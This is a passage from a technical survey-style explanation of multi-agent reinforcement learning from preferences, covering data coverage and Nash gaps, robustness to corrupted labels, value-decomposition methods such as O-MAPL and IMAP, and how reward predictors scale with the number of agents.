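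When each agent has its own labels, a centralised predictor can't shift reward freely from one agent to another, as it can with team labels, because each agent's reward has to predict that agent's own labels. For example, company 1's labels rule out the predictor that gave both robots a reward of 2.

The learning is offline, meaning the algorithm has a fixed set of recordings and can't try out new actions. Whether it can find an equilibrium depends on what those recordings contain.

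### Why recordings of an equilibrium are not enough

For a single agent, recordings of an optimal policy can be enough to learn a policy about as good, provided the algorithm assigns low value to anything outside the data. Zhang and colleagues show that this fails with several agents. They construct two games that produce the same data but have different equilibria. The following pair of games works the same way.

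Two rival couriers each choose the north or the south route. If they take the same route, neither gains anything. If they split up, the courier on the faster route takes a job worth 1 from the other. In equilibrium, both take the faster route, which is north in game A and south in game B.

The recordings show only couriers who take the same route. Every reward in them is zero in both games, so each label is equally likely to go either way. The data include the equilibrium of the true game but can't be used to tell which game is the true one.

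More labels would not help. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that courier 1 and courier 2 go north. In game A, courier 1 earns $p - q$ on average. It could earn $1 - p$ more by always going north, and courier 2 could earn $1 - q$ more by doing the same, so the Nash gap is $2 - p - q$. In game B the gap is $p + q$. The two gaps add up to 2, so any joint policy has a gap of at least 1 in at least one of the games.

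Unilateral data solve the problem by adding recordings in which one courier goes south while the other goes north. In game A, courier 1 loses 1 when it alone goes south, so when that recording is compared with one where both go north, 73% of courier 1's labels favour the latter. In game B, most of its labels favour the recording where it goes south alone.

### How uncertainty turns into a Nash gap

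The data need not cover cases in which several agents change their behaviour at once, but the reason still needs explaining. The algorithm can't verify that such cases are harmless, so it has to treat them cautiously.

Many different rewards fit a finite set of labels reasonably well. Together they give a range of plausible values for each agent under each joint policy. Call the top of the range $\overline{V}_i(\pi)$, the bottom $\underline{V}_i(\pi)$, and the width $W_i(\pi)$, with each agent's arbitrary constant fixed in advance. A cautious estimate of the gap assumes the best about every deviation and the worst about staying:

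$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} \overline{V}_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \underline{V}_i(\pi)\right].$$

The algorithm picks the joint policy $\hat\pi$ with the smallest estimate. If the ranges contain the true values, the true gap of $\hat\pi$ is no larger than its estimated gap, which in turn is no larger than the estimated gap of the equilibrium $\pi^*$. At $\pi^*$ no deviation really pays, so only the uncertainty is left:

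$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; 2\sum_i \max_{\pi_i} W_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side contains only the equilibrium and the deviations of one agent at a time. Joint policies with poorly covered deviations get a large estimated gap, so the algorithm avoids them.

For linear rewards, the width has a standard form. Let $x$ be the difference between the average features under a policy and under some reference behaviour, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix built from the feature differences of all compared pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity so that it has an inverse. Up to a factor $c$ that depends on the number of features and the desired confidence,

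$$W \approx c\,\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}.$$

If $x$ changes one feature by 1, and 100 comparisons each change that feature by 1, the width is about $c/10$. With 400 such comparisons it is about $c/20$, so halving the width takes four times as many labels. If no comparison varies the feature, the width stays large regardless of the dataset's size. An agent's value also depends on where its actions lead, so when the transition probabilities are unknown, the recordings have to cover the transitions too.

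Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds the Nash gap by this kind of uncertainty. The printed bound has no factor for the number of agents. One would expect such a factor because the gap is a sum over agents. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* includes one in its bounds.

None of this explains how to collect unilateral data, which consist of departures from an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. The experiments avoid this problem by treating trained expert teams as the equilibrium and replacing one member with a weaker agent.

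### From the theory to the experiments

The system that Zhang and colleagues test differs from the one they analyse:

| | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reward | depends on the state and the joint action | depends on the state and the agent's own action |
| Goal of each agent | its own reward | the sum of all agents' standardised rewards |
| Choice of policies | smallest estimated Nash gap | value decomposition, an ordinary method for cooperative teams |
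| Measure of success | Nash gap | return |

The narrower input adds the assumption that an agent's reward doesn't depend on what the others do at the same moment, and the sum makes the team reward additive in the agents' actions. In the corridor, if all four outcomes are equally common in the data, going is worth $(3 - 4)/2 = -0.5$ on average to either robot, and waiting is worth $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. Both robots would therefore wait, which isn't an equilibrium and has a Nash gap of 6.

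Summing the centralised rewards also gives competing agents the same goal. Robot 1 would then get the same reward whether it or robot 2 went first. This does no harm when the agents already share a goal, but it means that the experiments test the advice about data coverage and not the learning of conflicting interests.

It is also unclear whether the labels in the experiments rate individual agents or whole teams. The loss formula and the overview diagram have one label per agent, but the description of the experiments refers to team returns. If each agent's label is based on the team's return, and each agent's predictor has to match its own label, then every predictor is trained to account for the whole team's result from one agent's behaviour.

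Training each agent's predictor separately on team labels would make credit assignment worse than training their sum on those labels. In the earlier example, skill adds 3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Suppose the agents' skill levels agree in 95% of recordings. Recordings with a skilled agent 1 then have returns 3.9 higher on average than those with an unskilled agent 1. For agent 2 the difference is 3.7, because a skilled agent 2 nearly always has a skilled teammate. Separate predictors would therefore give the two agents almost equal credit. More labels of the same kind would not change that, whereas a sum trained on team labels could eventually recover the values 3 and 1.

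### Four mixtures of data

To test the coverage theory, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on four mixtures of recordings. The differences were largest in Overcooked, the cooking task for two agents:

| Recordings in the dataset | Return in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| Experts, teams with one weaker member, rookie teams and random teams | 238.9 |
| Experts, teams with one weaker member and random teams | 221.8 |
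| Experts (three quarters) and random teams | 35.3 |
| Experts only | 3.4 |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts. Expert recordings alone were nearly useless, and adding entirely random teams helped only a little. The big improvement came from recordings in which one agent played worse than its teammate.

However, the policies are trained on the same recordings as the reward predictor, and an algorithm trained only on expert play has little data on what happens after a mistake. A test of the coverage theory for rewards would use one large set of recordings to train the policies and vary only the comparisons used to train the reward predictor.

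### Two penalties

Zhang and colleagues add two penalties that the theory doesn't use in this form. One is the sum of the squared differences between the rewards of successive steps, which smooths the learned reward. If a three-step clip has a total reward of 3, this penalty is 9 for rewards of 0, 0, 3 and zero for 1, 1, 1, so minimising it spreads the reward evenly.

Rewards spread evenly over time are easier to learn from because the agents get some feedback before they finish a task, but they can also be misleading. In a kitchen, for example, if the predictor spreads the reward for delivering a meal over the preceding steps, an agent that carries a meal around without delivering it may collect part of the reward.

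The other penalty, which keeps the policies close to the recordings, is a practical version of the caution in the theory. With $\tilde r_i$ for agent $i$'s standardised reward and $\mu$ for a model that imitates the recordings, the policies train on

$$\sum_i \tilde r_i(s, a_i) + \beta \log \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s).$$

Setting $\beta = 10$ raised the Overcooked return from 0 without the penalty to about 240, but at this value the penalty dominates most individual choices. If the imitation model gives one joint action a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, their penalties differ by $10 \times \log 10 \approx 23$. Each agent's rewards are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, so with two agents the learned rewards would have to differ by more than eleven standard deviations per agent to outweigh the penalty. The learned reward can matter at a single step only when the actions have similar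 probabilities, such as 0.5 and 0.4, for which the penalties differ by about 2.2. A reward difference that lasts for many steps would count for more.

The penalty can favour good behaviour even without preference labels. Suppose that in some state half the recorded actions come from experts who always do the same thing, and half from agents who choose at random among six actions. The expert action then has a probability of 0.58 and each of the others 0.08. A policy that maximises the logarithm of this probability will always choose the expert action, and so do better than the average recording.

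This can't be the whole explanation, because the return was only 3.4 with expert recordings alone, when the imitation model should have been at its best. The return may have been low because a learner restricted to those recordings never sees a penalised joint action, so its value estimates for actions outside them can be badly wrong. Random teams would supply some of the missing examples, but the mixture of experts and random teams also did poorly.

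The penalty was therefore necessary in Overcooked, but so was something else in the data, which could have improved either the rewards or the value estimates. Two controls that are easy to run would help to separate these explanations. One would train policies with $\beta = 10$ and a learned reward of zero, and the other would train them on rewards learned from shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues report no baseline that only imitates the recordings, although such a baseline was hard to beat in the StarCraft tests by Kou and colleagues.

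*O-MAPL* (2025) objects more broadly to training a reward model before the policies, because the reward model needs a large set of preferences to cover the states and actions, and a mismatch between the two phases can make the policies worse. The result with $\beta = 0$ looks like such a mismatch, since the reward model learned from recorded behaviour and policy training could then favour behaviour outside the recordings. The penalty keeps the policies close to the recorded behaviour, but it also limits how far they can improve on it.

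### When some of the labels are wrong

The coverage theory assumes that every label follows the Bradley–Terry model. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* also uses a separate label for each agent, but it allows an attacker to inspect the data and arbitrarily change the labels and recordings in up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons. It proves an upper bound on the Nash gap under this corruption but reports no experiments.

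The method estimates each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the logistic regression to the comparisons that match it best and discards the rest. Suppose an agent's reward is 2 higher for one behaviour than for another, and 100 honest comparisons split 88 to 12. If an attacker flips ten labels, the split becomes 78 to 22 and the estimated difference falls to 1.27. Discarding the ten worst-fitting labels leaves a split of 78 to 12 and raises the estimate to 1.87.

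If there was no attack, trimming makes the estimate too high because it removes a judge's ordinary inconsistency as if it were corruption. Discarding ten labels from the honest data leaves a split of 88 to 2 and an estimate of 3.8. A designer who overestimates the share of bad labels will therefore also overestimate how much the agents care.

The guarantees depend on coverage. Under uniform coverage, the comparisons vary every direction of the features, and the recordings also cover the transitions. With $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, and leaving out other factors, the Nash gap is then at most of order

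$$n\,\epsilon^{1-o(1)} + \frac{n}{\sqrt m}.$$

With uniform coverage, the first term is nearly proportional to the corrupted share $\epsilon$. With unilateral coverage, it becomes $n\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% therefore cuts the term by about three quarters with uniform coverage, but only by half with unilateral coverage. In both cases, more data reduces only the second term.

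Thin coverage makes an attack easier. If only 2% of comparisons show courier 1 going south alone, someone who can change 2% of the data can reverse all of them and make the slower route look faster. The theorem for uniform coverage rules this out by requiring the coverage constant to be at least five times the corrupted share.

The full bound in the same theorem multiplies $\epsilon$ by a factor that grows like $e^H$, where $H$ is the length of the recordings. For ten steps, this factor is already above 22,000. This is probably because long recordings can differ so much in total reward that the labels become almost certain. A judge picks the better recording more than 99.99% of the time whether the difference is 10 or 12, so a few false labels can hide the size of the difference. The stated bound for unilateral coverage grows only as $H^{5/2}$, so it may be more useful for long recordings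 despite its weaker dependence on $\epsilon$.

With unilateral coverage, many rewards fit the labels almost equally well, so the algorithm can't treat its first estimate as nearly correct. It searches the plausible rewards for those that maximise the Nash gap, then chooses the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap under them. The search requires knowing how the gap at the equilibrium changes with the rewards, but the equilibrium is unknown. The algorithm instead uses a robust average of the feature differences between the two groups of recordings that the judges compared. The resulting search direction is biased, but the paper proves that it is good enough for the bound.

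Neither of these algorithms is practical, because both search over all joint policies. The paper's third algorithm is much faster and looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents may follow a shared random signal, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For the corridor, the signal could be a traffic light that lets each robot go first half the time, so that each earns 2 on average. If one robot ignored the light, it would earn only $-0.5$ by always going or 0.5 by always waiting. Unlike robots with independent policies, these robots need a common signal when they act.

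When parties have different interests, one may gain by labelling dishonestly, and trimming can't solve this problem. Suppose company 1 labels every comparison as if waiting were worth −10 to it. Robot 1 then always prefers to go, so in the only equilibrium it goes and robot 2 waits, which gives company 1 the corridor every time. If all pairs of outcomes are equally common in the comparisons, the lie changes about 40% of company 1's labels. Its labels all fit the false reward, and a method designed for a small share of bad labels can't detect the lie.

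## Splitting the value function instead of the reward

The methods in this section learn a value function from comparisons and derive the reward from it, unlike AMADPO, which trains policies without a reward. With these methods, a designer can give each agent its own value function instead of its own reward.

Let $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ be the total discounted reward the team can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. Let $V(s)$ be what it can expect before it chooses an action. $Q$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

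$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

In the earlier example of a team two steps from a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right joint action has a $Q$ of 0.81 and leads to a state worth 0.9. The implied reward is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$. When the team reaches the reward, $Q$ is 1 and nothing follows, so the implied reward is 1.

*O-MAPL*, which The Viet Bui, Tien Mai and Thanh Hong Nguyen presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, computes $V$ from $Q$ with the formula

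$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,\mathbf{a})/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ is the joint policy that produced the recordings. The result lies between the average and the highest $Q$. With two equally common joint actions worth 1 and 0, $V$ is 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 for $\beta = 0.1$. The formula describes a team that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $Q$ determines $V$, each $Q$ implies exactly one reward.

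### A preference loss on values

The Bradley–Terry model needs a total for each segment. The method, also called O-MAPL, puts the implied reward into that total:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ Q(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \right].$$

Training adjusts $Q$ until the probabilities fit the labels, and there is no separate reward predictor. The idea comes from IPL, a single-agent method by Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh. An extra term in the loss stops the implied rewards from growing without limit.

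Calculating $V$ exactly would require a sum over all joint actions, and ten agents with 16 actions each have about a trillion. O-MAPL instead trains $V$ on recorded joint actions with the loss

$$J(V) = \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{(Q-V)/\beta} - \frac{Q-V}{\beta} - 1 \right].$$

Its slope is zero when the average of $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$ is 1, and solving this for $V$ gives the formula above. Training alternates between the two losses.

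If $\gamma$ is close to 1, most of the values in a segment's total cancel:

$$R(\sigma) \approx V(s_1) - V(s_{H+1}) + \sum_t \left[Q(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) - V(s_t)\right].$$

The last sum measures how good the team's decisions were, which is close to what Knox and colleagues think people judge. A loss without the two values at the ends would be closer to their regret model. O-MAPL keeps those values, so it still models judges as comparing summed rewards.

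### One value function per agent

In O-MAPL, each agent has a $q_i(o_i,a_i)$ and a $v_i(o_i)$ that read only its own data. A mixing network, an idea from earlier algorithms for known rewards, combines them into values for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(o_i,a_i) + b, \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(o_i) + b.$$

The weights are never negative. If they are also fixed, each agent can find its part of the best joint action by choosing the action that maximises its own $q_i$.

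*O-MAPL* uses this linear mixture rather than a two-layer network partly because it makes the loss convex in the local values. A convex loss has no suboptimal local minima in which training could get stuck. The loss is also convex in the mixing weights. A two-layer mixing network loses both properties, and earlier work found that such networks overfit small offline datasets.

Convexity is a reason to prefer linear mixing, but it does not support the paper's claim that training is guaranteed to converge to a unique solution. The algorithm updates $q$ and $w$ together, and the loss is not convex in both at once. Suppose the rejected segment's total is higher than the preferred segment's by $wq$. The loss is 0.69 both at $w = 0$, $q = 2$ and at $w = 2$, $q = 0$, but it is 1.31 at the midpoint, $w = q = 1$. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The loss is also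 not convex in the weights of the neural networks that output the local values.

The implementation also differs from the simple formula in that another network computes the mixing weights and the bias $b$ from all the agents' observations and, for $Q_{\text{tot}}$, the joint action. The bias alone can represent any team value. In the lever game, it could return 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch while every $q_i$ stayed at zero. O-MAPL's $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is therefore centralised, although it contains local value functions.

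### Additive values and additive rewards

With fixed mixing weights and a fixed bias, splitting the value function does not avoid the choice between local and centralised inputs. It replaces the assumption that the reward is additive with the assumption that $Q$ is additive. In a one-step game there are no later rewards, so $Q$ equals the reward, and an additive $Q$ fails on the levers just as an additive reward does.

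Over several steps the two assumptions come apart. Take $\gamma = 1$ and two tasks with two robots:

- **Crate.** If both robots lift a crate now, the team earns 1 now. Otherwise a crane lifts it at the next step, and the team earns 1 then.
- **Passage.** The robots have one chance to enter a narrow passage. One robot alone gets through, but two block each other. At the next step, each robot on the far side earns 1.

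| Task | Joint action | Reward now | Value of the next state | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | both lift | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crate | one lifts or neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passage | one enters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passage | both enter or neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crate's reward depends on an interaction between the robots' actions, so no sum of local predictors can represent it. But $Q$ is 1 whatever the robots do, so a constant value of $\tfrac12$ for each robot represents $Q$ exactly. If both robots can see whether the crate is still on the ground, their $v_i$ can supply the rest of the implied reward.

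The reward in the passage is additive because each robot's part depends only on that robot's position, so local predictors can learn it perfectly. But the $Q$ at the entrance has the same form as the lever game with one robot's actions swapped, and the best additive $Q$ is a constant. Here a designer would do better with local reward predictors and a centralised critic.

An additive $Q$ can thus imply an interaction in the reward only if later rewards cancel that interaction. When the interaction affects what an agent should do given its teammates' simultaneous choices, $Q$ contains an interaction too. O-MAPL's mixing network can represent both tasks because it takes all observations and actions as input. The designer still has to choose inputs, but for the mixing network instead of the reward predictor.

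### From team values to separate policies

Given $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$, O-MAPL trains each agent's policy to imitate the recordings. Every recorded joint action has the weight

$$e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta},$$

which is the same for all agents, so a good move within a bad joint action counts for little. *O-MAPL* proves that the resulting policies together solve the team's weighted imitation problem as well as any policies that choose independently. The proof is short. The log-probability of a joint action is the sum of the agents' log-probabilities, so the problem splits into one problem per agent.

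This consistency between local and global policies doesn't ensure coordination. Suppose $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is exactly right for the levers, all four joint actions are equally common in the recordings, and $\beta = 1$. Matches get a weight of 1.46 and mismatches 0.54, so a team that could choose jointly would match 73% of the time. But each of an agent's two levers occurs in one match and one mismatch, so each agent learns to play both equally often, and the team matches half the time.

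A bias toward one action in the recorded play can partly break the tie. If each agent independently plays left 60% of the time in the recordings, and $\beta$ is so small that only matches count, each learns to play left 69% of the time, which raises the share of matches from 52% to 57%.

### O-MAPL's results

Bui, Mai and Nguyen tested O-MAPL on 19 StarCraft maps and on three tasks from MAMuJoCo, which splits the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. They used 2,000 labelled pairs of recordings per StarCraft map and 1,000 per robot task. The rule-based labels mark the recording from the better of two datasets as preferred. For StarCraft, they also had GPT-4o label pairs using a summary of each battle's length and the units' final health.

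The prompt instructs GPT-4o to prefer recordings in which allies keep their health and enemies lose theirs, and to choose the shorter of two similar recordings. A short program could apply much the same rule, so these labels provide little evidence about whether a language model can judge teamwork.

Four other methods used the same data:

- IPL-VDN works like O-MAPL but adds up the local values with weights of 1.
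- Behaviour cloning imitates the preferred recordings.
- SL-MARL trains a reward predictor first and then trains policies with OMIGA, an offline algorithm.
- IIPL runs single-agent IPL separately for each agent.

The win rates below are averages over the 19 maps, calculated from the paper's tables. The other columns show returns with rule-based labels:

| Method | Win rate, rule-based labels | Win rate, GPT-4o labels | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
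|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% | 1,114 | 1,406 | 4,382 |
| IPL-VDN | 32.5% | 35.6% | 847 | 1,376 | 4,288 |
| Behaviour cloning | 25.8% | 29.9% | 808 | 1,304 | 4,120 |
| SL-MARL | 24.4% | 29.5% | 890 | 1,334 | 4,234 |
| IIPL | 22.8% | 26.6% | 782 | 1,312 | 4,029 |

IIPL did worse than imitation on average in StarCraft. It has the same credit problem as reward predictors trained separately on team labels. IPL-VDN also uses local values but trains their sum on the label. With rule-based labels, this raised the average win rate by about ten points over IIPL, while O-MAPL's mixing network added fewer than three more. Training the agents' values together therefore helped much more here than letting the team value depend on their combined behaviour.

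Mixing gave a small but fairly consistent gain. With rule-based labels, O-MAPL beat IPL-VDN on 16 maps, tied on one and lost on two. The result on any single map is weak evidence, because the reported standard deviations are often above 20 points.

SL-MARL tests reward learning less cleanly because it also differs from O-MAPL in its policy algorithm, and the paper does not specify whether its reward predictor is local or centralised. On the Corridor map with rule-based labels, SL-MARL won 49% of battles, against 89% for imitation and 93% for O-MAPL. But it beat imitation in the robot tasks every time, so learning a reward first is evidently not always harmful.

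All five methods had higher average win rates with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's. GPT-4o probably picked better recordings, since even plain imitation of the preferred recordings improved. The rule ignores what happened in the battle, so it can rank a better team's defeat above a poor team's lucky win.

The methods rarely improved much on their data. The recordings had average returns of 1,354 in Hopper and 1,515 in Ant, higher than any of the five methods achieved. They also had higher average returns than every method on all five maps with Terran units. These averages include recordings from poor teams, so a method that learned to pick out the good behaviour should have exceeded them.

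### One network, two reward signals

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents IMAP, a method from the same three researchers. Its agents keep practising in the environment, which reveals the reward only at the end of an episode. IMAP turns these results into preferences. In StarCraft, for instance, it ranks a win above a loss.

It then trains local values and a linear mixing network on the preferences, much as O-MAPL does, and reads two kinds of reward from them:

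$$R = Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) - \gamma V_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}'), \qquad r_i = q_i(o_i,a_i) - \gamma v_i(o_i').$$

The team reward $R$ trains a centralised critic through a global advantage, and the agent rewards $r_i$ help to train each agent's policy through a local advantage. An advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Apart from the local advantages, policy training follows MAPPO, a standard algorithm that gives every agent the same advantage.

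The theory assumes that an agent's next observation $o_i'$ depends only on its own observation and action, but IMAP uses the next observation that actually occurred. If a teammate blocks the agent's path, $o_i'$ changes and so does the agent's reward $r_i$. The reward is therefore not quite a local predictor, even though $q_i$ and $v_i$ are both local.

Value decomposition narrows the freedom of centralised agent rewards, but team preferences still don't fully determine these rewards, because training constrains only the sums of the local values. Suppose the mixing weights are 1 and both agents can see when a delivery has just happened. Adding 1 to $v_1$ in those states and subtracting 1 from $v_2$ leaves $V_{\text{tot}}$ and every preference probability unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, agent 1's reward for a delivery falls by 0.99 and agent 2's rises by the same amount. The labels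 are therefore consistent with a version in which agent 1's own reward discourages deliveries.

The local advantages have another weakness. With mixing weights of 1, an agent's advantage at a single step is

$$r_i + \gamma\,[V(s') - V(s)],$$

where $V$ is the critic's value. IMAP adds the same quantity from later steps, shrunk by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.94$ per step. Suppose one agent unexpectedly passes a plate to a teammate, who uses it to earn 1 at the next step:

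| | Passing agent's local advantage | Global advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The pass: value rises from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The next step: teammate earns 1, value falls to 0 | $0.94 \times (-0.99) \approx -0.93$ | $0.94 \times (1 - 1) = 0$ |
| Total credit for the pass | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The teammate's reward offsets the fall in value in the global advantage, but the passing agent's own advantage doesn't include that reward. If the code follows the printed formula, agents get very little credit for help that leads to reward immediately, and more for help that leads to reward much later. The paper argues that the local updates agree with the team's objective, but its proof treats one agent's action as if it had no effect on another agent's advantage.

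### What IMAP's experiments separate

On nine StarCraft maps, MAPPO won 10% of battles on average when it received only the final result. SL-MAPPO, which trains an ordinary reward predictor on the preferences and gives every agent that predictor's output, won 22%. IMAP won 33% with preferences based on the final result and 36% with preferences from Qwen-4B, a small language model.

An ablation replaces the local advantages with the global one. Setting its results beside those of SL-MAPPO gives a rough idea of where IMAP's gains come from, because all three columns use MAPPO to train the policies:

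| Robot task | SL-MAPPO | IMAP, global advantage only | IMAP, local advantages for policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| Reacher | −358 | −317 | −182 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |
| Swimmer | 29.8 | 31.9 | 34.0 |

In Hopper, learning the reward through values did not help, and the whole gain came from the local advantages. In HalfCheetah, more than half of the gain came before the local advantages were added. On the three StarCraft maps with ten units on each side, the local advantages raised the win rate by only about two points, roughly one standard error with five random seeds. The case for agent-specific signals is much stronger in the robot tasks. But the agents in those tasks share one body and constantly affect each other's next observations, which the theory assumes does not happen.

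The quality of the judge mattered more in StarCraft. On the maps with five units on each side, IMAP won 44% of battles on average when preferences were based only on who won. With labels from Gemma3-270M, a very small language model, it won 30%. With labels from the larger Gemma3-4B and Qwen-4B, it won 48% and 49%.

Better language models have an advantage early in training, when wins are rare. If a team wins 1% of its battles, only about 2% of random pairs contain a win and a loss, so the final result gives no preference for the rest. A language model can still rank the defeat in which the team did more damage above the other.

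### Working without an explicit reward

O-MAPL's main advantage is that it has no separate phase in which policies are trained to maximise a predicted reward and can exploit the predictor's mistakes. Its values also account for where actions lead, which has to be learned in later training when a reward predictor is used. IMAP gives up part of this advantage, because it extracts rewards from the values and trains a new critic and new policies on those rewards.

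The implied reward is harder to inspect than the output of a reward predictor because both methods use the next state that actually occurred instead of the average over possible next states. Suppose an action earns nothing now and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the action's $Q$ is 0.5. The implied reward is then $-0.5$ after the good outcome and $+0.5$ after the bad one, although the true reward is zero both times, so someone reading these numbers step by step would conclude that the good outcome was a mistake.

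A small percentage error in the values can also exceed the reward. If $Q$ and $V$ are both around 50, a 2% error in either changes the implied reward by about 1, which may be more than the reward for a typical step.

*O-MAPL* checks its implied rewards by adding them up over whole recordings. On every StarCraft map, the totals averaged positive for preferred recordings and negative for rejected ones. On one map with rule-based labels, the averages were 9.25 and $-8.36$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference that large means the judge would almost never choose the rejected recording. The rule always chooses the recording from the better dataset, so the rewards fit the labels well, but the totals don't show whether the rewards are right for any particular moment or agent.

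Values are also harder to reuse than rewards when the environment changes. Suppose someone removes the crane from the crate task. The robots must now lift the crate themselves, but the old $Q$ still gives 1 to every joint action, so it doesn't favour lifting. The old reward is still correct, because it gives 1 when both robots lift. To keep that reward, a designer can train an ordinary reward predictor on the implied rewards before the change, which also averages out the randomness in individual steps. That predictor again needs either local or centralised inputs, and with local inputs it could not represent the reward for lifting together.

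## Input size and feedback cost as the number of agents grows

Suppose each agent has 10 possible observations and 5 actions, and the designer stores the learned reward in a table. A local predictor shared by all agents needs 50 entries. A centralised predictor needs an entry for every combination of the agents' observations and actions, or $50^3 = 125{,}000$ entries for three agents and $50^{10}$, about $10^{17}$, for ten. With a separate table for each pair of agents, ten agents need 45 tables of 2,500 entries each, or 112,500 entries in total.

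| Table | 3 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local table for everyone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One table for each pair | 7,500 | 112,500 | 3.1 million |
| Joint table that ignores which agent is which | 22,100 | $6 \times 10^{10}$ | $5 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Joint table | 125,000 | $10^{17}$ | $9 \times 10^{84}$ |

A neural network can predict rewards without storing the table. With one input for each possible observation and action of each agent, ten agents need 150 inputs, and a first layer of 64 units has 9,600 weights. For combinations missing from the training data, the network generalises from similar ones. This works only if the data include the combinations that matter.

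For example, suppose each of ten robots stands in a doorway 10% of the time, independently of the others, and robots that meet there crash. A dataset of 500 comparisons of 50-step segments contains 50,000 steps. A given pair of robots meets in the doorway in about 500 of those steps, and a given trio in about 50. Each label covers 100 steps, so the network also has to learn that the crash determined the label. But if it treats all pairs alike, it can learn from about 22,500 meetings instead of 500.

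### Shared weights, pooling and attention

A network with shared weights gives the same output for agents with the same inputs. In the earlier example, where skill adds 3 for one agent and 1 for the other, a shared local predictor whose only input is whether an agent is skilled has to add 2 for both. Including each agent's role in the input removes this restriction, but the predictor then has fewer examples of each role to learn from.

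A centralised predictor can also be designed so that the order of the agents doesn't affect its output. A shared network turns each agent's data into a vector, the predictor adds or averages the vectors, and a second network turns the result into a reward. The second network's input is the same size for three agents as for fifty. This design can represent interactions between agents, unlike a predictor that scores each agent separately and averages the scores.

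Averaging can discard information needed to predict the reward. Three agents at positions $-1$, 0 and 1 on a line have the same average position as three agents crowded at 0, although only the first arrangement succeeds in the landmark task. If the vectors also contain squared positions, the averages of the squares are 2/3 and 0, so the second network can distinguish the two cases. The first network has to learn such features from the labels.

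Attention, which MAPT uses, keeps more of this information because it compares every agent with every other. Each layer makes 100 comparisons per step for ten agents and 2,500 for fifty. If a model treated every agent at every step as a separate token, ten agents over 50 steps would need 250,000 comparisons per layer. Comparing the agents within each step first, and then comparing the steps, takes only 7,500.

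The input size and the amount of feedback required are modest for the team sizes in the experiments so far. Learning which agents affect each other is probably harder. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses attention to learn this, but it trains on rewards from the environment, whereas preference-based learning has one label per pair of segments.

### Terms for pairs of agents

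A designer who expects interactions mainly between pairs can build that into the predictor:

$$\hat r(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} f_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j).$$

Here $E$ is the set of agent pairs that may interact. Carlos Guestrin and colleagues introduced this form, called a coordination graph, for value functions. A reward of this form can represent the levers, the narrow passage and collisions between any two agents.

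It can't represent everything that three agents do together. Suppose a crate moves only if three robots all lift, which is worth 1. With all joint actions equally common, the least-squares fits are:

| Robots lifting | True reward | Additive fit | Fit with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |

The pair terms reduce the squared error by three quarters. But with them, the predicted reward falls when the first robot starts lifting, whereas with the additive fit it rises. A more accurate predictor can therefore be worse for training a team that has not yet discovered lifting.

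*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) shares weights across the pair terms and limits each term to the histories of its two agents. On a StarCraft map with eight enemies, each agent has 13 actions, so a pair term for values has 169 outputs. The paper reduces the number of outputs by approximating the $13 \times 13$ table with a few products of single-agent functions. A reward predictor has less need for this approximation because it can take the recorded actions as input and return a single number, whereas a value function has to rate every action so that the agents can choose one.

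The designer must also choose which pairs of agents to include. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, but only 100 of them interact if each agent interacts with four others. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) describes methods that fix the list of pairs in advance and others that adapt it to the situation. The predictor is additive again for any pair missing from the list, so two agents at a pair of levers would learn nothing if their pair were left out.

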